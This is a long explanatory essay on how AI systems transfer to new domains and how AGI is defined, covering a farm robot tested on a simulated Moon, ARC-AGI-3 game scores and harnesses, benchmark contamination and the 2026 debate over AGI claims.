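In *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation*, Santra, Robbins and Yoshida (2025) trained a program to steer a farm robot, then ran it on simulated lunar ground without further training.

The robot, called Adam, has four wheels, is nearly two meters long and carries harvested produce out of orchards. In each training attempt, the program had to drive the robot across a 15-by-15-meter field to a goal. The researchers placed ten trees, the start and the goal at random. The program received twelve numbers, including the robot's position, the direction of the goal, its wheel speeds and signals for obstacles in front and behind. An attempt succeeded if the robot came within half a meter of the goal's center and failed if it hit a tree, left the field or ran out of time. The program learned by trial and error, with rewards for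 getting closer to the goal and penalties for obstacles.

To simulate the Moon, Santra and colleagues replaced the trees with gray boulders and made the ground a similar gray, so that the obstacles stood out less. They reduced gravity to the lunar value, changed the friction and put the goal somewhere the program had not been before. Over ten runs, each with at least 169 attempts, the program succeeded 46.69% of the time on average, and 73.33% in the best run.

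Santra and colleagues interpret this as retaining "a high level of effectiveness". We can't tell whether it did, because they don't report how often the finished program succeeded on the farm. A simple measure of what survives a change of domain is

success rate in the new domain / success rate in the old one.

The program succeeded in 46.69% of its attempts on the Moon. It therefore kept about 93% of its ability if it had succeeded in half of its attempts on the farm (46.69 / 50), but about 49% if it had succeeded in 95% of them. Either is possible, since the paper describes its performance in training as promising but unstable.

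The paper doesn't clearly explain the failures. It states that the rovers avoided the obstacles in all cases, but also that obstacles close to the starting point caused many failures, because a collision ended the attempt at once. If the second statement is right, some of the failures had little to do with the Moon, since a tree beside the starting point would cause the same trouble in an orchard.

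The simulated Moon was also easier than the real one in some ways. Its bumps came from the same generator as those on the farm, and the program always had its exact position. The simulation left out the nearly invisible craters and disappearing shadows that Scott had to contend with. The experiment is valuable mainly because the program had no lunar data, and no human help once it started. Researchers who repeat it can easily measure the success rate on the farm, which this version lacks.

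### A few minutes of practice after landing

Wheel slip shows more directly why experience on Earth can mislead a rover. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. To avoid this, a rover needs to notice when its wheels are turning without moving it forward. Slip is

1 − (distance traveled / distance commanded),

so a rover that should have gone 10 meters and went 6 has a slip of 0.4.

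Viviano, Omi and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet-To-Lab*, report that programs trained on Earth to recognize wheel slip do poorly on lunar ground, because weaker gravity changes how wheels sink and how soil bears weight. To make a model for a new rover on the Moon, they combine one model trained on that rover under Earth's gravity with two trained on different rovers under lunar gravity. A search procedure selects and blends the three models' parameters, using a small set of examples that the new rover collects after it lands.

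That set contains 150 to 200 examples of two seconds each, or about 5 to 7 minutes of driving over 45 to 60 meters. The blended model classified slip better than models merged by other methods, although again the researchers tested it only in simulation.

The Apollo 15 crew also needed several minutes before the rover's handling felt natural, but the similarity is partly a coincidence. The new rover would start with what two other rovers had learned on the Moon, whereas no one had driven there before Scott. People would also have to label the new rover's examples by comparing images with its commands to work out how far it had really moved, but Scott felt the rear end swing out and knew at once what was wrong. The new rover could use what the other two had learned only because the same twelve measurements describe the motion of all three, and a rover with legs could not use those measurements.

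### Distance, data and human help

We can now compare the main cases by how far each system went from its training, what it was given for the journey and what people did for it:

| System | What was new | New data or context | Human help | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve in America | Country and side of the road | 500 hours | Engineers retrained it | Close to its British level |
| Wayve in over 500 cities | City | No fine-tuning for any city; a little earlier local data for 341 of 560 | Supervisor in the car | Drove in all of them, at an unknown takeover rate |
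| Waymo in San Diego | City | Months of preparation | Safety drivers at first | Public service with no driver |
| Claude on Mars | Planet and command language | Engineers' data and lessons | Simulation, review and corrections | Two completed drives |
| Farm robot on the simulated Moon | Ground, obstacles and gravity | None | None during the test | 46.69% success |

The farm program, the only system that had neither new data nor human help, failed more than half the time. It is also the only one with a published failure rate. Neither its failures nor the larger systems' successes show how well the larger systems would do alone, because the farm program is tiny by comparison and people supplied part of what the larger systems needed in each new place.

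The AI systems also received human help at a different point than the Apollo crew did. Scott trained for months, but once he was on the Moon he adjusted his driving without being retrained. When Wayve's system did poorly in America, engineers collected data and retrained it. The farm program repeated its mistakes because the researchers had switched off its learning before it reached the Moon. Claude revised its route before the drive but could not learn from the ground during it. Even the slip detector, which is meant to adjust after landing, needs people to tell it what happened to its wheels.

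## Whether AI systems learn unfamiliar games and tasks

Researchers can test whether an AI system learns something new by inventing a game, leaving out the instructions and counting how many moves the system needs to work out what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games built by ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests. Developers can't train a model on a game they have never seen, although they may have trained it on similar ones.

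### A game without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The screen changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or how to win. An AI model receives the grid as text, with a short message that it is playing a game and should try to win.

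ARC Prize wants to measure four abilities: exploring, working out the rules, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. A single level of a game can require all four. Suppose a player presses the first key and a small blue block moves up. A second press moves it up again, but a third does nothing because a gray line is in the way. The player now knows what one key does and that gray lines are probably walls. In a corner they notice an outline of the block turned on its side, and they guess that they have to turn the block and put it there. If they are right, the level ends and the next one begins, with the same rules and perhaps a new one.

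As with the first ARC puzzles, the designers assume only basic knowledge, which here includes knowing that objects can bounce or fall and that some pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues found that people were much slower at a video game without familiar pictures, and here neither people nor models have them.

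ARC Prize also has a rough test of whether two games are really different. Suppose the shortest program its developers can write to solve each game has 200 lines. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too alike. The test uses program length as a practical measure of the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, in two sets of 55, and uses one of these sets for its official scores. The private games are harder, and few of their rules appear in the public ones.

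### Counting moves against people

To set a standard, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, which doesn't show that any one person could solve them all or that most people could solve each one.

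The score for a level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of moves the model made and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%, although ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that completed the first three levels with twice as many moves as people, and then got stuck, would score

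(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%.

A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of learning.

The formula counts only moves, so a model can compute for any length of time between them without penalty. In Chollet's terms, the score reflects how much experience of the game a player needs, but does not account for the player's prior knowledge.

An average person would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI benefits if the human average is low, but the scoring rule makes its estimate plausible. Someone who finishes every level in 1.5 times the median number of moves scores 44%, and many testers didn't finish.

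### From half a percent to 62.7%

The best official scores rose more than a hundredfold in about six months:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize at first compared models with the second-best of ten people, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In April, ARC Prize switched to a comparison with the median, which doubled that score. It also rewrote the message that models receive to invite them to pass notes to their next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that six earlier models were not retested because this would have cost about $40,000.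 Those models might have done better with the new message, but the change is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the rise.

AI systems also reached high scores quickly on the earlier ARC tests, once they began to make progress. Scores on the first test stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025. The best commercial model it had verified by that December, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on the new version. A later Anthropic model reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A model's failure on the newest test is evidently a poor guide to what its successors can do a year later.

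### What the second harness adds

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model see earlier moves and any notes it chose to write in its replies, but not the private reasoning that led to each move.

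According to OpenAI's July description of the official setup, the harness also drops the oldest messages once the record reaches 175,000 characters. A picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so the record can hold about 42 pictures. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 moves, so the harness could drop the first moves of a level before a model finishes it.

The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI had already tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this doesn't show which model is better, because Opus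 5 earned its score on the private games, which are harder.

Astra hardly needed private reasoning when it had the Provider Adapter, scoring 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none" and at least 98% at every other setting. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard scores partly measure how well a model records its thinking in those replies.

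Whether results obtained with extra help reflect the model's own ability depends on what the help contains. In an early trial, researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. With it, the model went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had put much of the solution into the harness, and it didn't transfer to the second game. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no information about the games. Chollet made the same distinction in responding to OpenAI's results, according to The Decoder. He said that harnesses custom-made for the test are off limits, but general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair if testers report the settings and the cost.

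This seems right for judging whether a system can learn, because nobody made the human testers forget their reasoning after every move. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, because their memory features differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

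Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call a summary of the record another workaround for missing long-term memory. The workaround has few drawbacks in a game that people typically play for seven or eight minutes, but success in that game doesn't show that a summary would be enough for a job that lasts months.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even successful AI systems would still need more moves than people, because they would have to explore more. That was true of the program that won a 2025 preview contest with a score of 12.58%. It learned to predict which moves would change the picture, then tried a great many of them. The newer models tend either to fail to understand a game or to finish it about as efficiently as people.

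AI systems are still expensive to run on unfamiliar games. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether practice at mathematics helps with anything else

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models that improve at mathematics also improve at other things. They first compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that, for most of them, the gains in mathematics had not transferred to other fields. But the models differed in size, design and training data, so the comparison couldn't show why some did better than others.

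Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions by a larger model, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct, which is a form of reinforcement learning. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

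| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Practising mathematics helped the rewarded copy with everything else, while the copy that imitated solutions lost more than half its score on the third group of tests. Goldfeder and colleagues treat negative transfer as a reason to build specialists, but this experiment suggests that negative transfer can depend as much on the training method as on the subjects.

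Huan and colleagues' explanation is that training with rewards changes a model less. The rewarded copy practiced on solutions it had written itself, while the other copy had to adopt a different model's writing style. On mathematics problems, the rewarded copy mainly changed how it used words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so". The other copy also changed how it used many words unrelated to the problems.

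The second row of the table makes transfer look larger than it probably was. On one of the four tests, a planning test, the model's score rose from 10.7 to more than 65 with either method. Without that test, imitation raises the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, and rewards raise it to 46.2. The model may have started so low on the planning test because it could not yet answer in the expected form, which almost any training in answering questions might fix.

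The rewarded copy's gain of about ten points on the other three tests is still good evidence of positive transfer, but weaker evidence that the model can learn a new domain. Its pretraining almost certainly included science and computer code, so practice at mathematics may have helped it make better use of what it had already learned. Mathematics, science and coding also share many elements, including the habit of checking one step before taking the next, and Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts transfer between tasks that share elements.

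### Better learners or familiar games

ARC Prize attributes the rise in scores on its games to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize's view that stronger logic lets Opus 5 explore and plan more independently. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model is much more efficient at learning new environments. Scores could also have risen because developers trained the newer models on games like these.

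ARC Prize itself believes that something like this happened with its earlier tests. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every new puzzle would resemble one in training. As evidence, ARC Prize reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colors, but nobody had told the model so or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model's training included ARC puzzles, but not how much they helped, because people have discussed the public puzzles online for years.

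The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the new games became public, so Anthropic could have trained the model on imitations of them. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official scores, but it tests the models over the internet and can't inspect how a company trained them.

Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, gives some support to this explanation. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC Prize's games. In one puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It can't have learned them by playing, so it must have recognized the kind of game or guessed well. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8. We would expect this from a model that had practiced one genre, but one game is a small sample, and Ning can't tell what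 data Anthropic used.

Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain the effect of the harness. With the same training, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second, which let it remember more of the game so far. A model that recognized every game at sight would have little need to remember what it had tried, so at least part of Astra's success with the second harness probably came from learning during play.

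ARC Prize interprets the low number of moves as a sign that Astra needs less experience than people do. But it could also come from practice on similar games. The human testers had never seen such games, and someone who had played a thousand of them would also waste fewer moves.

A game released after a model's training data ends may still be similar to games the data covers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game that came out after the model's training cutoff. But the first Slay the Spire came out years earlier, and players have written a great deal about it.

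Both explanations can be true. A model that trains on thousands of invented games might learn how to approach an unknown game, for example by trying each key once before planning. That would be real transfer, much as David Scott's practice on the trainers prepared him for the Moon, but nearer transfer than the scores suggest. What the model learned might not help much outside games, since ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which many other tasks lack.

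Two experiments could help show whether newer models score higher because they learn better or because they have practiced on similar games. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with all ARC-like games removed from its data, and compare their scores. Only developers can afford this, and they have little incentive to publish a bad result. Outsiders could write new games after a model's release, in a format unlike ARC's, using common rules for half of them and strange rules for the rest. If a newer model improves equally on both halves, it has probably become a better learner, whereas improvement only on the common half is more likely due to practice.

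Records of play could also help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game. A similar comparison could show whether a model worked out a rule from what happened or assumed it from the start. ARC Prize also estimates the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows the rules, and the extra moves in a first attempt are roughly the moves used to explore. If a model keeps coming close to the minimum in games where nobody could guess what the keys do, it must have information from a source other than its own play.

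Finally, evaluators could give people the same advantage by letting a group of testers practice on imitation games for a week before trying the private ones. If these testers then needed as few moves as Astra, its lead over the original testers would be weak evidence that it learns faster than people do.

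## Where to draw the line, and who says it has been crossed

Suppose GPT-6 Astra learned to operate a simulated lunar rover after ten hours of practice. We couldn't tell from the lunar rover analogy whether that made it an AGI, because the analogy includes only one driver, one new vehicle and "a little extra training". Anyone who wants to use the analogy as a definition has to supply the missing details.

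### What the story leaves open

The story doesn't specify who the driver is. David Scott was a pilot with months of training, and a machine that needs more practice than he did might still learn faster than most commuters. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues use percentiles of adults with the relevant skill. Scientific American points out that Morris and colleagues don't provide a way to determine how skilled those adults are.

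We also don't know how different the new domain has to be, or how many new domains a system has to learn. These choices depend on each other, since someone who treats city driving as a single domain could say that Wayve's tour of 500 cities included no new domains. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks, or how many, a system must handle before it counts as general.

"A little extra training" could mean an afternoon or a month, and it matters who does the work. A system might practice alone, or engineers might retrain it, as Wayve's did in America, or correct its plans, as NASA's did for the drives on Mars. Even modest help can decide the result. With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would have failed on ARC Prize's games with one harness and passed with the other. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model was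 the same both times.

The standard of success matters too. A few successes in a row, such as the two drives on Mars, prove little about reliability. Repeated attempts can also make a weak system look strong if its developer reports only the best one. A system with a 20% chance of passing a test on each attempt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The industry's word for rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score is "benchmaxxing". Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blame it for changes in some of OpenAI's published figures for Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. (Corrections of honest mistakes would look much the same from outside.)

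The driver in the story also has a body. A model that runs only on servers could steer a rover through software, but it couldn't climb into the seat or change a wheel. If AGI requires a body, such a model can't qualify, however quickly it learns mathematics or law. Its developers could connect it to a robot, but if it then failed a task, the cause might be the robot's hands rather than the model.

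To see how these choices interact, imagine a system that can already drive a car. Testers let it practice on ten unfamiliar machines, including a forklift, a crane and a lunar rover. They call it general if it matches a chosen person on at least seven of them. Its abilities are the same in every row of this table:

| Practice on each machine | Person to match | Machines matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
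| 20 hours | Adult with a day's instruction | 9 | Pass |
| 2 hours | Adult with a day's instruction | 7 | Pass |
| 20 hours | Professional operator | 7 | Pass |
| 2 hours | Professional operator | 3 | Fail |

The system passes if the testers make either change alone but fails if they make both. If they also raised the pass mark from seven machines to eight, the system would pass only in the first row. Testers should therefore choose the settings before they see any results, and publish the number of machines as well as the verdict.

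### The same answer by different methods

Even when testers have fixed all the settings, a pass shows that a system did the task but not how. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that inferring general intelligence from a test score is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but some other kind of system might also pass, so passing doesn't prove that a system is generally intelligent.

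One of Roitblat's examples is a puzzle about a checkerboard, which has 32 black squares and 32 red ones. If two opposite corners, both red, are cut off, can 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, cover the remaining 62? A program could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that every domino covers one square of each color, but the board now has 32 black squares and only 30 red ones. Both methods give the right answer, but the person's also works immediately on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, while the program would have to start its search again and would probably never finish.

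Developers have used test-specific methods on real problems. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two groups of six simple drawings and has to say what the first group has in common that the second lacks. In 2018 the developer Kharagorgiev turned this into a multiple-choice question, so his program only had to pick which of two drawings belonged with the first group. He also pretrained it on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. The program did passably, but Roitblat attributes most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had replaced an open-ended problem with a much easier one.

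Roitblat suggests that a developer could pass ARC, Chollet's grid puzzles, by generating every pattern that fits the test's assumptions and having people label the rules. There are far too many patterns to do this literally. A 3-by-3 grid in ten colors has a billion possible patterns, which would take one person more than 30 years to label at one per second, and ARC's grids can have 900 squares. But it may be enough to train a model on so many invented puzzles that most new ones resemble puzzles in its training data, which ARC Prize believes has happened.

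Publishing a test makes this easier, because later models will probably be trained on the test and discussions of it. Practice also helps people. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice for the SAT, an American college admissions test, raises scores by 115 points. Few people would conclude that the practice had made the student much more intelligent, and a model can practice on far more old tests than a student can.

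Evaluators can respond by keeping tasks secret, so developers can't train on them, and by using many different tasks, so no single trick works on all of them. If they suspect a program has memorized "no" as the answer to the checkerboard puzzle, they can cut off two corners on the same side instead. This removes one square of each color, so the dominoes fit.

Roitblat thinks benchmarks have no value for inferring how a system succeeded. This seems too strong. A pass can't prove that a method is general, but it can be good evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system uses a general method, which would pass the test 80% of the time, and an 80% chance that it uses a test-specific one. If the test is public and the specific method would also pass 80% of the time, a pass tells us nothing, and the chance that the method is general stays at 20%. If the tasks are secret and varied,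 and the specific method would pass only 5% of the time, the chance after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%.

Justifying the 5% is the hard part. A task stops being secret once its text passes through a company's servers, and tasks that look varied may share a format that developers can prepare for.

Keeping tasks secret also doesn't address another of Roitblat's objections, that a benchmark needs questions with known answers, which many human problems don't have. To protect Venice from flooding, somebody first had to decide whether to think about raising the city, building barriers or reducing carbon in the atmosphere, and no answer key could show which was right. An evaluator could ask experts to judge a system's proposals, but the experts might disagree.

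### Whether generality comes in degrees

The line would be easier to draw if general intelligence were a distinct mechanism that a system either has or lacks, because no system would then be halfway to AGI. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on why advanced AI may be very hard to make safe, defends this view.

The essay compares general intelligence with *Turing-completeness*, the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A basic calculator can do only its built-in operations. A machine with a few more kinds of instruction, such as storing a result and choosing the next step based on it, can run any program. According to the essay, people passed a similar threshold when they became able to form new abstractions about anything. They can think of many chess moves as a strategy, or many traders as a market, and then reason about the strategy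 or market directly.

The essay argues that language models lack this ability, although they can look as if they have it. If we tell a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. It has never seen the word before, but it may only have filled in a blank in an arithmetic procedure it learned in training. The essay suggests that models do everything this way, using increasingly abstract procedures for physics, philosophy and so on, and that only further training can add a new procedure.

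This hypothesis is clear but, according to the essay, hard to test from outside. The models have been trained on nearly every abstraction people have written down, so it is difficult to find a problem that requires a new one. The essay also notes that a general mechanism could start out weak and rarely used, in which case a system's abilities would improve gradually even though the mechanism had appeared suddenly. The rise in scores on ARC Prize's games looks gradual, but that does not rule out the hypothesis.

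The comparison with Turing-completeness also shows why a sharp threshold might have little practical use. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern data center can, but too slowly to be practical. Even if two systems had the general mechanism, someone choosing one to operate a rover would still need to know how quickly each learns.

Graded schemes start from what people can observe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, from a single specialized task to the full range of human tasks. The word "agent" has been similarly hard to define. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions, including learning and adaptation.

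A graded scale fits the current evidence better than a single threshold, because systems differ in how many things they can do and nobody has found the mechanism the essay describes. But a law that applies only to AGI needs a cutoff, and a five-level scale has four boundaries to dispute instead of one. If the essay is right, a graded scale could also make developers dangerously overconfident, because safety methods that worked in tests at one level might fail on a system that seems only slightly more general.

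### The verdicts of 2026

During 2026, some people announced that AGI had arrived, while others said it was close or still missing something essential. Much of the disagreement came from differences in how they defined AGI, and some didn't define it at all.

In a Nature comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that human-level intelligence was already here. In their view, a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is. This is a form of the breadth definition with a fairly low bar.

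Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the arrival even earlier. He and Peter Norvig announced it in a 2023 essay because language models could by then do things nobody had directly trained them to do (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Like Goertzel, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. In people, language and reasoning are separable, since some brain injuries destroy language but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models don't separate them in this way.

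Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. It would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite verdicts, because Agüera y Arcas judges a model by what it can do, while Bach looks at how much it needed in order to learn.

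The claims in September concerned GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was reasonable to feel that its era had begun (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold.

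Both had been more specific earlier in the year. Huang had said that AGI already existed, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman had estimated that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is a demanding test of breadth because even the system's weakest abilities have to be good enough.

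OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which would allow a more careful check. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one for automating multi-step workflows. Neither score shows whether Astra outperforms people.

OpenAI's GDPval is a more relevant test, covering tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra at launch. Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lower ranking is a reason to doubt the claim, although ranking models against each other doesn't show how either compares with human workers.

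AGI Society compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI and finds that nobody had tried Astra on some of them. It also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped check it. Crediting Astra with the solution would make its abilities look broader than the evidence shows.

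The most quoted evidence that Astra was AGI came from the games of ARC Prize, whose president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that Astra represented meaningful progress but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. When ARC Prize released them, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objected most directly to Huang's announcement. "Declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports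 that Marcus estimated Astra might complete one or two of them.

Marcus and Brundage settled the tasks and the pass mark in advance, which Huang and Brockman did not do. But "one or two" is Marcus's own judgment, not a test result, and another pair of researchers could have picked ten other tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called the model impressive. He thought the key question was how robust its abilities were, and expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

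The debate moved on to superintelligence after November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has more than 17 million lines, written in a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed the main independent technical checks by November 27, although the institute that offers a prize for solving the problem had not yet recognized it as solved.

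If the proof holds, it counts against Roitblat's 2025 claim that language models could not solve problems that require insight and have no known answer, since this solution could not have been memorized. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in work of this kind, so the insight may have been partly Alpöge's.

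Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived but named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of data still don't have "level 5" cars, which can drive without human help in all conditions. One reader countered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

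LeCun's comparison also holds the machine to a higher standard than the person. Hardly any 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice can drive safely in all conditions, so most new drivers would fail the test he sets for cars. He is still right that a mathematical proof is weak evidence about driving. Musk judged AI by its most advanced achievement, while LeCun judged it by tasks that most people find easy.

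Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, took a more moderate view. After the November results he raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he did not think it had already arrived.

### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on who could declare that AGI existed. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

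The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by a profit threshold of $100 billion, about the maximum that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but this threshold did not measure what OpenAI's systems could learn.

The companies also had to agree on who could declare that AGI had been reached. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could originally do so, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Regardless of what they believed about intelligence, OpenAI had a reason to prefer a loose definition and Microsoft had a reason to prefer a strict one.

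In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Under the terms listed in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived before then, so it would lose less from a declaration than under the earlier terms.

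Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year under such an arrangement, and a system matched ordinary adults two years before it matched professionals. The choice between a panel that required the first standard and one that required the second would be worth $10 billion. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or which test they would use. A panel can prevent one company from deciding alone, but experts like Bach and Agüera y Arcas would still have to agree on a definition before they could verify that a system met it.

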